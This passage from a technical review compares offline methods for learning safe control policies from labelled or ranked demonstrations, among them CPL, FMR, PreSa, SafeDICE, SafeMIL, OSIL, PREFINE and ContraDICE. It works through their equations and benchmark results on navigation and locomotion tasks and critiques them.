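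Take two three-step segments that start at the mouth of the corridor, and set $\zeta=\gamma=1$:

| Step | Segment A | Label | Probability | Segment B | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter | +1 | 0.2 | Turn away | −1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Drive on | +1 | 0.5 | Drive on | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Drive on | 0 | 0.5 | Turn back | +1 | 0.5 |
| Total label, product of probabilities | | +2 | 0.05 | | −1 | 0.20 |

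The labels rank A above B, but the policy gives this ranking a probability of only $0.05/(0.05+0.20)=0.2$, so the loss is 1.61. If training changes the probability of entering to 0.8 and of turning away to 0.2, the two products swap values, so $P(A\succ B)$ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

However, the loss gives equal weight to the log-probability of every action in a segment. Turning back was the right move, and the evaluator rated it as such, but CPL makes it less likely because it belongs to the losing segment, whereas FMR would make it more likely. CPL also ignores the size of the difference between two segments' totals, so it treats −1 against −2 the same as −1 against −60.

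Many comparisons reduce this problem. A good action tends to appear in segments with higher totals, so across many pairs the segments containing it should win more often than they lose. Hejna and colleagues found that CPL generally improved as they compared each segment with more of the others. Poole and Lee compared 20,000 segments of 64 steps densely, which allows up to about 200 million pairs. No person could make that many choices, so their results don't show how CPL would perform with ordinary human preferences.

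With a limited set of recordings, many policies can fit the same comparisons equally well, and some of them favour actions that nobody recorded. CPL counters this by multiplying the losing segment's score by a number below 1, which was 0.85 in Poole and Lee's experiments. In the example, doubling both products leaves the ordinary loss unchanged, but with this factor it lowers the loss from 1.81 to 1.72. The factor therefore encourages the policy to stay close to recorded behaviour, including some of the behaviour that lost.

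### How DVL and CPL compare with FMR

On the navigation tasks at 10-50, Poole and Lee obtained these results:

| Method | PathM success | PathM misalignment | PathBB success | PathBB misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCOIL, no labels | 0.855 | 0.150 | 0.592 | 0.237 |
| DVL | 0.520 | 0.308 | 0.400 | 0.287 |
| CPL | 0.565 | 0.302 | 0.573 | 0.273 |
| ReCOIL with FMR | 0.947 | 0.020 | 0.708 | 0.097 |

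ReCOIL with FMR did best on every measure. Its lead of about 40 percentage points on PathM is much too large to be noise, but its 14-point lead over CPL on PathBB is less certain because there were only five seeds. DVL and CPL, which used the labels, also did worse than ReCOIL did without them, so the labels did not make up for whatever else these methods lacked.

DVL and CPL both depended heavily on aligned data. Cutting the number of aligned demonstrations from 50 to 10 lowered success on PathM by 25 points for DVL, 31 for CPL and 4 for ReCOIL with FMR. On PathBB, success dropped by 37 points for DVL and by 21 for each of the other two. With all 50 aligned demonstrations, DVL and CPL reached the goal on PathBB about as often as ReCOIL alone and spent less time in hazards.

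The locomotion results are more favourable to preference learning. On SlowHop, CPL had a lower misalignment rate than ReCOIL with FMR at 50-50 (0.022 against 0.029) and at 25-50 (0.024 against 0.047), but a higher one at 10-50 (0.071 against 0.066). On SlowSwim, both methods matched the return of the aligned demonstrations and almost never broke the speed limit. These differences are too small to show which method is better.

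CPL's 64-step segments may suit SlowHop particularly well because each can contain the whole block of 51 steps that the labelling rule marks when a violation begins. In the arena, a wrong turn may take only a few steps, and the rest of the segment can obscure it. CPL did badly on SlowWalk, with a return of 0.562 and a misalignment rate of 0.414 at 10-50, which Poole and Lee attribute to the 729 possible actions.

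DVL earned the highest return on SlowWalk at all three ratios. At 10-50 it scored 0.943, compared with 0.690 for ReCOIL with FMR, but it broke the speed limit more often (in 31 per cent of steps, compared with 17 per cent). Its returns were close to or above those of the aligned demonstrations on all three locomotion tasks. This fits the explanation based on loops, because a walking task has no endpoint to reach, and the designer wants the robot to keep collecting +1 for slow, steady steps for as long as possible.

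DVL's agents may have failed at navigation because they circled through positively labelled areas, or because they lacked ReCOIL's way of matching the aligned recordings. The navigation results alone don't show which explanation is right, but checking whether the unsuccessful agents were circling would help.

### Differences besides the use of labels

Poole and Lee conclude that FMR makes better use of evaluative feedback than DVL or CPL. But the winning method in their comparison combines FMR with ReCOIL, which was already the strongest of their four imitation algorithms. Cloning with FMR gives a different picture. At 25-50, the first number in each cell is success or return and the second is the misalignment rate:

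| Task | Cloning with FMR | DVL | CPL | ReCOIL with FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathM | 0.88, 0.10 | 0.66, 0.23 | 0.80, 0.16 | 0.97, 0.01 |
| PathBB | 0.65, 0.20 | 0.65, 0.18 | 0.69, 0.20 | 0.88, 0.07 |
| SlowSwim | 0.95, 0.03 | 1.00, 0.02 | 1.00, 0.002 | 1.00, 0.0004 |
| SlowHop | 1.05, 0.20 | 1.08, 0.12 | 0.99, 0.02 | 1.00, 0.05 |
| SlowWalk | 0.79, 0.21 | 1.01, 0.15 | 0.72, 0.33 | 0.93, 0.06 |

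When combined with cloning, FMR does better than DVL and CPL on PathM and about as well on PathBB, though at 10-50 on PathBB its misalignment rate of 0.33 is higher than both of theirs. DVL has a lower misalignment rate than FMR with cloning on all three locomotion tasks, and CPL has a lower one on two of them.

This comparison is biased the other way. Except on SlowWalk, cloning with FMR had no positive labels on the aligned steps, so it had less information than DVL and CPL about which recordings to trust.

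The methods also differ in how they handle actions labeled bad. DVL ends in weighted cloning, which can only copy such an action less, while CPL and FMR can lower its probability directly. To stay near the recordings, FMR keeps a full imitation loss alongside its penalty, and CPL relies on the comparisons and its bias setting.

Poole and Lee also tuned the methods differently, searching a grid of 120 combinations of settings for CPL but mostly reusing ReCOIL's settings for DVL. CPL's poor navigation results are therefore harder to blame on too little tuning. A cleaner experiment would keep the imitation algorithm and the labels fixed and vary only whether the labels are used as a reward, a ranking loss or FMR's penalty.

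### Are preferences fundamentally insufficient?

Poole and Lee claim that preferences are "fundamentally insufficient" for aligning sequential behaviour where precision is essential. Their main reasons are that the better of two segments may still be misaligned, and that comparing random pairs makes it hard to target a particular mistake.

Both points are true of a single comparison, but a large set of comparisons can contain much more information. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the best policy from unlimited preferences if people choose according to regret, with some random error. Comparisons can't determine an absolute reward, but CPL's scores are log-probabilities, and the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so CPL can't raise all the scores together. The comparisons then determine what the agent should do, even though they don't show whether any particular run was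 acceptable.

The proof doesn't cover 60 recordings or people whose choices follow some other rule. Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on human choices between recordings of simulated robots, and on one walking task it scored 48.3, against 71.6 for a method that fits a reward first. They suspect the cause was a single annotator who followed a rule planned in advance. But labels that follow a rule aren't always a problem, since CPL did well on two of Poole and Lee's three locomotion tasks, where the labels also come from rules.

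The SlowHop and SlowSwim results also count against the strong form of the claim. At 25-50, CPL broke the speed limit in 2.4 per cent of steps in SlowHop and 0.2 per cent in SlowSwim, although it was told only which segment in each pair was better. Those rankings were based on totals computed from absolute labels, and segments from the aligned recordings had an unusually clear advantage. Rankings can therefore be enough to correct behaviour when someone has deliberately paired good segments with bad ones. Choosing pairs this way answers the objection to random pairs, but it requires some of the knowledge that labels provide.

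### Safety inferred from crowd preferences

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study people who want different things but agree about safety. One person may want a robot to go left and another may want it to go right, while both want it to avoid the same areas. The researchers model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty of $-K$ for any unsafe step. If a run has at most $L$ steps, every safe run outranks every unsafe one for every person when

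$$K>2L\max|r_{user}|.$$

With 100-step runs and personal rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty $K$ has to exceed 200. A safe run then totals at least −100, while an unsafe one totals at most $100-K$, which is below −100. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons from such a crowd also ranks every safe run above every unsafe one, without anyone having to label a run as safe.

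This condition is hard to meet, because each person must prefer a useless safe run to an excellent one with a single violation. Even if everyone does, the ranking doesn't show where the boundary between safe and unsafe runs lies. A method that seeks only the highest-ranked behaviour may not need that boundary, provided the data contain safe behaviour.

A single reward model also learns the majority's goals. Suppose there are 100 possible runs, and one group ranks at least 25 others between any two runs whose order people disagree about. If that group supplies more than about 79 per cent of the comparisons, the model's whole ranking matches the group's. The model still ranks safe runs highest, but it may be a poor guide to any other task.

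Lin and Brown avoid this by learning a set of policies, each suited to a different pattern of preferences. One version of their method trains these policies with CPL's loss. For a new task, a second policy chooses among them to earn that task's reward, so it uses only behaviour that follows the crowd's shared standard.

On six tasks adapted from Safety-Gymnasium and a similar benchmark, Bullet-Safety, the CPL version incurred on average 2 per cent of the cost of an agent trained on the task reward alone, and earned 92 per cent of the reward of a method with access to the true safety signal. On SlowSwim, where a swimmer has a speed limit, the figures were 0.5 and 99 per cent. This is strong evidence that preferences can convey such a rule without anyone stating it.

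This isn't a direct test against FMR, because the new task comes with a reward, which imitation learning doesn't have, and the recordings include behaviour from agents trained to be safe. A program generated the preferences, using the same safety standard for every simulated person. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the preferences at random, safety got worse while task performance hardly changed. Real disagreement about what counts as safe could have a similar effect, which wouldn't show up in an evaluation based on task success.

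Poole and Lee's claim still holds in a weaker form: random comparisons are an inefficient way to correct brief mistakes when few recordings show acceptable behaviour, and absolute judgements can compensate for this. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) combines both kinds of feedback by building on CPL and adding a safe-or-unsafe label for each segment.

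## Learning from segments and trajectories marked unsafe

FMR needs a judgement for each action it corrects. A coarser label covers a stretch of behaviour or a whole run, and people often collect such labels anyway, for example when they report an accident or record a driver running a red light. But the label doesn't identify the action to blame. If a robot drives for 1,000 steps and spends 30 of them in a hazard, the label "unsafe" applies to all 1,000, though most were fine.

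Several recent methods learn from segments or trajectories marked unsafe, and their designers tested all but one on Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They differ mainly in how they use a label on a whole segment or trajectory to judge its individual actions.

### Segments marked safe or unsafe

Gong and colleagues built PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment) on CPL, the preference method that Poole and Lee compared with FMR. For each pair of segments, a person chooses the one that does the task better and separately marks each segment as safe or unsafe.

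PreSa first clones all the segments to get a reference policy $\pi_{ref}$. It then scores a segment $\sigma$ by how much more likely the new policy makes the actions in it:

$$\psi(\sigma)=\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Let $z$ be the average score of all segments, and let $y$ be $+1$ for a safe segment and $-1$ for an unsafe one. PreSa uses the policy as a classifier, with this probability of giving a segment its correct label:

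$$p(y\mid\sigma)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y(\psi(\sigma)-z)}}.$$

The safety loss is the average shortfall from certainty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{safety}=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[w_y\,(1-p(y\mid\sigma))\big].$$

The weights $w_y$ stop the more common label from dominating. The loss falls as safe segments rise above the average score and unsafe ones drop below it. PreSa makes this a condition on CPL's loss, with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Leaving out the weights, the problem is

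$$\min_\pi\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \mathcal{L}_{CPL}(\pi)+\lambda\big(\delta-\mathbb{E}[p(y\mid\sigma)]\big).$$

The multiplier rises while the average probability is below $\delta$, which was 0.9 in the Safety Gym tests. A policy can meet this threshold on average and still misclassify some segments badly.

The score is a sum of log-probabilities, so training pushes down every action in an unsafe segment equally, whether or not it caused the violation. A harmless action recovers only if it also appears in enough safe segments. The push is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it fades for segments that the policy classifies confidently, correctly or not, much as FMR's penalty fades when the policy is nearly certain.

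In most of the tests, a program labeled segments as safe or unsafe from the true cost, scaling the limit to the segment's length. A limit of 20 unsafe steps in 1,000 allows 1.28 in a 64-step segment, so a segment that long counts as unsafe if it has two or more unsafe steps.

### A simple filter does better than PreSa

Gong and colleagues used the DSRL datasets, where a normalised cost below 1 counts as safe. Their main table covers ten Safety Gym tasks, and an appendix covers all 21. Safe-RLHF, one of the methods they compared, learns separate reward and cost models before it trains a policy.

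| Method | Reward, 10 tasks | Cost, 10 tasks | Reward, 21 tasks | Cost, 21 tasks | Safe on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 1.23 | 15 of 21 |
| Cloning of safe segments | 0.28 | 1.20 | 0.38 | 1.34 | 10 of 21 |
| Safe-RLHF | 0.24 | 1.50 | 0.32 | 1.70 | 8 of 21 |
| Cloning of safe runs | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 17 of 21 |

The last row shows behavior cloning on only the runs whose true cost is within the limit, as Liu and colleagues also did. This filter beats PreSa on both reward and cost, on the ten tasks and on all 21. The gap in cost is probably larger than the main table suggests, because PreSa's ten individual costs average 0.89, not the printed 0.78. Over all 21 tasks, PreSa's average cost is above the safety limit, mainly because of high costs on Hopper (5.89) and half-cheetah (4.11).

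The filter ignores rewards and needs only one yes-or-no label per run, whereas PreSa used 10,000 preferences and 20,000 segment labels per task. Gong and colleagues nevertheless group the filter with methods that have access to true rewards and costs, and note that PreSa has much less information. A fairer argument for PreSa is that its labels would be easier for people to give, since few people could watch a 1,000-step run and tell whether it contained more than 20 violations. The filter also needs plenty of safe runs, which DSRL has. On DSRL's driving tasks, PreSa did better than the filter on both measures, with a reward of 0.32 against 0.18 and a cost of 0.51 against 0.58.

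Cloning safe segments is much less safe than cloning safe runs, probably because a segment can count as safe merely by ending just before a violation. A policy that copies such a segment learns to approach the hazard. On PointGoal2, one of the harder navigation tasks, cloning safe segments had a cost of 2.08, compared with 0.78 for cloning safe runs.

In another experiment, Gong and colleagues removed every pair in which the preferred segment was unsafe, including pairs in which both segments were unsafe. On eight Bullet-Safety tasks, reward dropped from 0.41 to 0.05 and cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. Comparing two unsafe segments therefore seems to help, although the filter also removed a lot of data. On one of these tasks, about 80 per cent of all segments were unsafe under the strictest limit.

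PreSa tolerates some labelling mistakes. It stayed within the limit on all four tasks tested when 10 per cent of the safety labels were flipped at random, but broke the limit on two when 30 per cent were flipped.

Gong and colleagues also collected human feedback for two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. Evaluators who didn't know which method had produced each run judged 85 per cent of PreSa's runs safe, compared with 77 per cent for CPL and 63 per cent for Safe-RLHF. CPL learned from a single preference per pair that combined safety with task performance, so PreSa had more information. The test was also small. If each task had ten runs from each of three seeds, PreSa had 51 safe runs out of 60 and CPL had 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

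### Subtracting the bad behaviour

*SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that has a few runs marked bad and a large unlabelled set that mixes good and bad runs, but no runs marked good. DemoDICE can't use such data because it needs aligned demonstrations.

SafeDICE assumes that the unlabelled data ($d^U$) mix exactly two kinds of behaviour, good ($d^E$) and bad ($d^N$), with a share $\eta$ of good behaviour. It recovers the good behaviour by subtraction:

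$$d^E=\frac{d^U-(1-\eta)\,d^N}{\eta}.$$

Since $\eta$ is unknown, SafeDICE subtracts as much bad behaviour as it can without making any frequency negative:

$$1-\hat\eta=\min_{s,a}\frac{d^U(s,a)}{d^N(s,a)}.$$

Suppose the unlabelled runs enter the corridor 40 per cent of the time and the bad runs enter 10 per cent of the time. The ratio of unlabelled to bad frequency is 4 for entering and 0.67 for turning away, so SafeDICE estimates that two thirds of the unlabelled behaviour is bad. After SafeDICE subtracts that share, its estimated good policy always enters. This is right only if good runs never turn away. If they turn away 20 per cent of the time to make a harmless detour, the estimated probability of entering is 0.2 too high.

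Jang and colleagues say this error is at most $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest ratio of good to bad frequency. Here $\epsilon$ is 0.22, so the limit would be 0.18, which is below the actual error. Their proof has a sign mistake, and correcting it gives $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, or 0.29. Both limits shrink to zero as $\epsilon$ does, so the method still works if some actions in the bad runs almost never occur in good ones.

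The rest of the algorithm follows DemoDICE and ends in weighted cloning, so SafeDICE also can only ignore a bad action. An action loses weight if it is more common in the bad runs than in the unlabelled data. Ordinary driving is about equally common in both, so it mostly keeps its weight.

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on two Safety Gym tasks, reaching goals and pressing buttons, using unsafe demonstrations from PPO and safe ones from PPO-Lagrangian. SafeDICE had a lower cost than behaviour cloning and three other baselines, both on average and in the worst 10 per cent of episodes. Its return on the button task was low, which they consider correct because the safe agent it should imitate also had a low return there.

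### A cost learned from sets of runs

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses the same kind of labels to learn a cost for every step. It relies on *multiple-instance learning*, in which a label applies to a group of examples, called a bag, instead of to each example. SafeMIL groups whole runs or short stretches of them into bags to cope with unsafe runs hidden in the unlabelled set. An unsafe run could also be treated as a bag of steps with at least one bad step, which might help identify the steps that made it unsafe, but SafeMIL does not use bags this way.

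A cost model $\hat c(s,a)$ gives each step a value between 0 and 1. The score of a bag $B$ of $K$ runs is its average predicted cost per run:

$$\text{Score}(B)=\frac1K\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t).$$

Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss to make a bag of bad runs score higher than a bag of unlabelled ones. Comparing single runs would often mislead, because an unlabelled run may be just as bad. If 20 per cent of the unlabelled runs are good, a bag of 8 contains at least one good run 83 per cent of the time, and a bag of 16 does so 97 per cent of the time.

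Burnwal and colleagues conclude that the bad bag should score higher with the same probability, but this conclusion requires all bad runs to cost about the same. When costs vary, one good run may not be enough to lower a bag's score below the other's. Large bags still help because averaging reduces random variation. Burnwal and colleagues used 128 runs per bag.

The model is trained only on totals, so it can separate the two kinds of bag only by assigning higher costs to steps that are more common in the bad runs. Raising the cost of a step that is equally common in both adds the same amount to both scores and leaves the loss unchanged. The method therefore identifies unsafe steps by their relative frequency, as SafeDICE does.

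SafeMIL then clones the unlabelled runs with the weight

$$w(\tau)=\exp\Big(-\frac1\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

where $\beta$ was 0.5. Each extra unit of predicted cost reduces the weight of a whole run to about 14 per cent of what it was, including the weight of its good steps. Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting each step by $1-\hat c(s,a)$, which made little difference on the two tasks they tested.

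The experiments used 50 bad runs and 200 unlabelled ones from DSRL. The costs below are the average number of unsafe steps per episode, minus the same average for a reference policy that had access to the true rewards and costs. T-REX is a preference method that ranks unlabelled runs above bad ones.

| Task | Cloning | SafeDICE | T-REX | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
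| Swimmer | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Point, circle | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Point, goal | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Point, button | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL had the lowest cost on all three speed-limit tasks, with returns between 0.87 and 0.99 times the reference policy's. In navigation, it was the best method on the goal task, but it did much worse than T-REX on the circle task and no better than plain cloning on the button task.

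The reported median improvement of 3.7 times over the best baseline is misleading because the costs are measured as differences from a reference policy's cost. The ratio of two differences can become very large when one is close to zero. On Ant, the reported improvement is about 30 times, but if the reference policy had a cost of 10, the actual costs would be 35.7 and 10.9, an improvement of 3.3 times.

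SafeDICE's results here are close to those of cloning on most tasks and worse on Swimmer. Its estimate of $\eta$ is a more likely cause than its assumption about the data, which held because the unlabelled sets contained only low-cost and high-cost runs. The estimate depends on the most extreme classifier output for any recorded step, so a single output of 0.99 would make SafeDICE estimate that only 1 per cent of the data are bad. A step three times as common in the bad runs would then lose only about 2 per cent of its weight, apart from any effect of later steps, and SafeDICE would be nearly the same as cloning.

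### Cloning with a penalty on future cost

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), a later method by the same researchers, drops the idea that runs are either good or bad. It allows the unlabelled runs to have any cost, but assumes that they do the task well. The researchers kept every DSRL run with more than 50 per cent of the total reward and marked 50 of the most costly ones as bad.

OSIL learns the cost of each step with two losses:

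- A *contrastive* loss trains the model to represent steps from the same five-step stretch similarly and steps from different stretches differently.
- A ranking loss makes the predicted cost of a bad run higher than that of an unlabelled run. It is the same as SafeMIL's loss with one run per bag.

Some of these rankings are wrong, because the unlabelled set also contains costly runs, but the bad runs do cost more on average.

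OSIL then learns $Q_c(s,a)$, the total future cost after an action, and trains the policy with

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{D^U}[\log\pi(a\mid s)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s,\pi(s))\big].$$

The first term is cloning, and the second penalises actions that lead to high predicted cost. The second term can therefore penalise an action for a violation that happens many steps later. It also applies to the policy's own actions, so OSIL, like FMR, can move the policy away from a recorded action even where the data contains no alternative. Unlike FMR, OSIL also estimates which alternative is safer, though the estimate may be wrong for actions unlike those in the data.

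The cloning term replaces the missing reward. Burnwal and colleagues prove that a policy's return can't be far below that of the recorded behaviour if the two policies are close in every state:

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_U)-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\max_s D_{KL}(\pi_U\,\|\,\pi)}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\pi_U$ is the policy that produced the recordings, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action. The guarantee is weak in practice because, with $\gamma=0.99$, return could drop by $20\epsilon$ even if the maximum divergence is only 0.01. Training also minimises the average divergence rather than the maximum, and the average can be small even if the policies differ greatly in rare states.

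OSIL starts from a limit on total cost, but its final loss doesn't include the limit. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ grows when the policy's actions look more costly than the recorded ones and shrinks when they look safer. A designer can therefore make the agent more or less cautious but can't set a specific limit, such as 25 unsafe steps per episode.

On the same six tasks as SafeMIL, OSIL's average cost was about 2.8 times lower than the best baseline's, measured relative to a reference policy with access to the true costs. It stayed ahead on the circle task when the number of bad runs fell from 50 to 5, although its cost rose. It also beat the baselines when 20 per cent of the bad runs were mislabelled. Replacing the learned cost with the true one made almost no difference on the speed-limit tasks. On the goal and button tasks, the learned cost produced safer agents that earned less reward,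 so it seems to have made them overcautious.

The result most relevant to Poole and Lee's problem is that none of the methods learned a safe policy on either of the two navigation tasks tested when the bad set also included low-reward runs. Burnwal and colleagues explain that an agent can fail in many ways, such as standing still or circling, and a few examples can't cover them all. OSIL and SafeMIL both assume that the unlabelled data show the task done well, which would not be true of Poole and Lee's wandering runs.

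### Correcting a policy that already works

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that does its task well but unsafely, and fine-tunes it on 100 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones. It adapts *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), a method for training language models on pairs of answers to the same prompt. In control tasks, two recorded runs rarely pass through exactly the same state, so they contain few comparable pairs.

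PREFINE makes the pairs itself. For each recorded step, it samples another action from the current policy in the same state. In a safe run, the recorded action counts as the better of the two ($a^+$), and in an unsafe run it counts as the worse ($a^-$). The loss for each pair is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{ref}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{ref}(a^-\mid s)},$$

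where $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the starting policy. A separate cloning term on the safe runs helps the policy keep its skill.

Like PreSa, PREFINE treats every action in an unsafe run as bad, but it compares each one with an action sampled from the policy. If the two actions are the same, their terms in the loss cancel and the policy doesn't change. If the sampled action is worse, the loss pushes the policy in the wrong direction. For example, if the agent brakes sensibly in a run that later becomes unsafe, and the sampled action is to accelerate, PREFINE treats accelerating as the better action. Safe runs that include similar braking can correct this.

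Verma and colleagues measure how often the recorded and sampled actions have different safety labels. The rate fell during training from about 70 to 62 per cent on half-cheetah and from 54 to 38 per cent on Walker. They interpret this rate as a measure of false labels, but it doesn't show how many comparisons were wrong, because a correctly labelled pair of one safe and one unsafe action would also have different labels.

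The results below cover seven Safety Gym tasks and list normalised reward first and normalised cost second. The averages come from the individual task figures.

| Task | Starting policy | Cloning of safe runs | SafeDICE | PREFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.93, 8.04 | 0.81, 4.23 | 0.79, 0.50 | 0.93, 0.13 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.99, 8.01 | 0.57, 4.10 | 0.70, 0.31 | 0.86, 0.15 |
| Hopper | 0.93, 8.24 | 0.60, 5.22 | 0.51, 2.12 | 0.66, 0.33 |
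| Swimmer | 0.94, 6.34 | 0.52, 4.83 | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.62, 0.36 |
| Walker | 0.93, 9.81 | 0.65, 3.21 | 0.68, 0.29 | 0.75, 0.03 |
| Point, goal | 0.64, 2.82 | 0.22, 0.82 | 0.24, 0.26 | 0.40, 0.24 |
| Car, goal | 0.44, 3.69 | 0.28, 0.31 | 0.32, 0.44 | 0.38, 0.30 |
| Average | 0.83, 6.71 | 0.52, 3.25 | 0.53, 0.59 | 0.66, 0.22 |

PREFINE met the cost limit on every task. It cut the average cost by 97 per cent but lost about a fifth of the reward. The claim that it retains the original policy's performance is true for Ant but not for Hopper or Swimmer.

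The cloning baseline looks suspiciously unsafe for a policy that imitates only safe runs. In Gong and colleagues' study, which also used DSRL, policies cloned from safe runs had a cost of 0.04 on Walker and 0.29 on Ant, compared with 3.21 and 4.23 here. The costs here are closer to those Gong and colleagues got by cloning all the runs (3.88 and 3.72). Having only 100 safe runs may account for some of the difference, but the baseline may also have been set up wrongly.

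PREFINE's cost is about the same as that of Gong and colleagues' filtered cloning on Walker and lower on the other four speed-limit tasks. PREFINE also earns clearly more reward on Ant, Hopper and Swimmer. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different cost limits.

SafeDICE also did much better here than in the SafeMIL study, meeting the limit on six of the seven tasks. The two studies used different data and cost measures, but the contrast is another reason not to rely on one paper's ranking.

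Without the cloning term, PREFINE's cost fell further, but its return dropped sharply within the first 10,000 training steps. Poole and Lee saw a similar trade-off at FMR's strongest setting.

### Attraction to good runs and repulsion from bad ones

A more direct way to use bad runs is to maximise the policy's divergence from them. Jang and colleagues rejected this because a KL divergence has no upper limit, so training can become unstable. ContraDICE, from Hoang and colleagues, pairs the repulsion with an attraction to good runs that is at least as strong:

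$$\min_d\ D_{KL}(d\,\|\,d^E)-\omega\,D_{KL}(d\,\|\,d^N),$$

where $d$ is the occupancy of the learned policy and $\omega$ is the weight of the bad term.

Subtracting one convex function from another usually gives a function that isn't convex and may have several local minima. With KL divergences, part of the subtraction cancels. Each divergence contains the same term, $\sum d\log d$, so the objective becomes

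$$(1-\omega)\sum_{s,a}d\log d\;-\;\sum_{s,a}d\,\big(\log d^E-\omega\log d^N\big).$$

The first sum is the negative entropy, which is convex, multiplied by $1-\omega$, and the second is linear in $d$. The objective is therefore convex when $\omega < 1$, linear when $\omega = 1$, and concave when $\omega > 1$. This cancellation is specific to the KL divergence, so with other divergences the objective may not be convex even when $\omega < 1$.

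Suppose good runs enter the corridor 90 per cent of the time and bad runs 20 per cent. For this single decision, the best policy enters with probability 0.9 when $\omega=0$, 0.997 when $\omega=0.5$, and 1 when $\omega=1$. When $\omega=2$, "always enter" and "never enter" are both local minima. A policy that initially enters less than about 0.7 per cent of the time would end up never entering, which is the worse of the two minima.

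ContraDICE estimates two density ratios with classifiers and combines them into a reward for each step:

$$\Psi(s,a)=\log\frac{d^E(s,a)}{d^U(s,a)}-\omega\log\frac{d^N(s,a)}{d^U(s,a)}.$$

A step gets a higher reward if it is typical of good runs and a lower one if it is typical of bad runs, so a harmless step that appears in both gets little penalty. A Q-function then passes these rewards back to earlier steps. The training loss contains $e^{\Psi/(1-\omega)}$, which makes values of $\omega$ near 1 impractical. With $\Psi=2$ and $\omega=0.9$, this factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

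ContraDICE trains its final policy by weighted cloning of the good and unlabelled runs. The repulsion affects only the weights, so if the only action recorded in a state is bad, ContraDICE still copies it.

When Hoang and colleagues added ten bad runs to the data for each of their 18 tests, the average score rose from 78.8 to 94.1. The score rose most, from 34.5 to 92.1, on a task in which a robot hand moves a ball. They chose $\omega$ separately for each task, which would be hard in purely offline training because checking a setting usually requires running the agent.

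These results don't show that ContraDICE makes agents safer, because none of the tasks came from Safety Gym, the scores measured only return, and the bad runs were unskilled rather than unsafe.

### What each method needs

The methods differ widely in what they require from the person labelling and from the rest of the data. The label count for SafeDICE comes from a test on a simulated walker outside Safety Gym, and the other counts come from the main experiments.

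| Method | Type of label | Labels needed | Assumptions about the unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning of safe runs | Whole run: safe or unsafe | Every run | None used, but enough safe runs must remain |
| PreSa | Segment: safe or unsafe, plus a preference within each pair | 10,000 pairs | None used |
| SafeDICE | Whole run: bad | 5 to 50 runs | Exactly two kinds of behaviour, with some bad actions that good runs almost never contain |
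| SafeMIL | Whole run: bad | 50 runs | Runs do the task well, some are safe, and the unsafe ones have similar costs |
| OSIL | Whole run: bad | 50 runs | Runs do the task well and cost less on average than the bad ones |
| PREFINE | Whole run: safe or unsafe | 100 safe and 20 unsafe runs | None used in fine-tuning, but the starting policy must do the task well |
| ContraDICE | Whole run: good or bad | 1 good and 10 bad runs | Some good behaviour to copy |

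## When correction helps with limited data

Most of Poole and Lee's comparisons keep the 50 imperfect recordings in the training data. Someone with 10 aligned recordings could take the simpler approach of discarding the other 50 and imitating the 10. Poole and Lee tested this in an appendix by training cloning and IQ-Learn on 10 randomly chosen aligned recordings and comparing them with ReCOIL plus FMR on 10 aligned recordings and 50 imperfect ones.

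In each cell below, the first number is the success rate or return and the second is the misalignment rate.

| Task | Overlap | Cloning, 10 aligned only | IQ-Learn, 10 aligned only | ReCOIL with FMR, 10-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathM | High | 0.710, 0.167 | 0.801, 0.088 | 0.947, 0.020 |
| PathBB | Low | 0.854, 0.068 | 0.883, 0.076 | 0.708, 0.097 |
| SlowSwim | High | 0.999, 0.0004 | 1.002, 0.0003 | 1.002, 0.0009 |
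| SlowHop | Low | 0.974, 0.014 | 0.973, 0.016 | 0.986, 0.066 |
| SlowWalk | Medium | 0.944, 0.071 | 0.769, 0.136 | 0.690, 0.165 |

FMR performed best only on PathM. On PathBB and SlowWalk, cloning the 10 aligned recordings gave better task performance and less misalignment, and it used no labels. On SlowHop the returns were similar, but the FMR agent broke the speed limit nearly five times as often. On SlowSwim the agents nearly tied, since all three had fewer than one violation per 1,000 steps.

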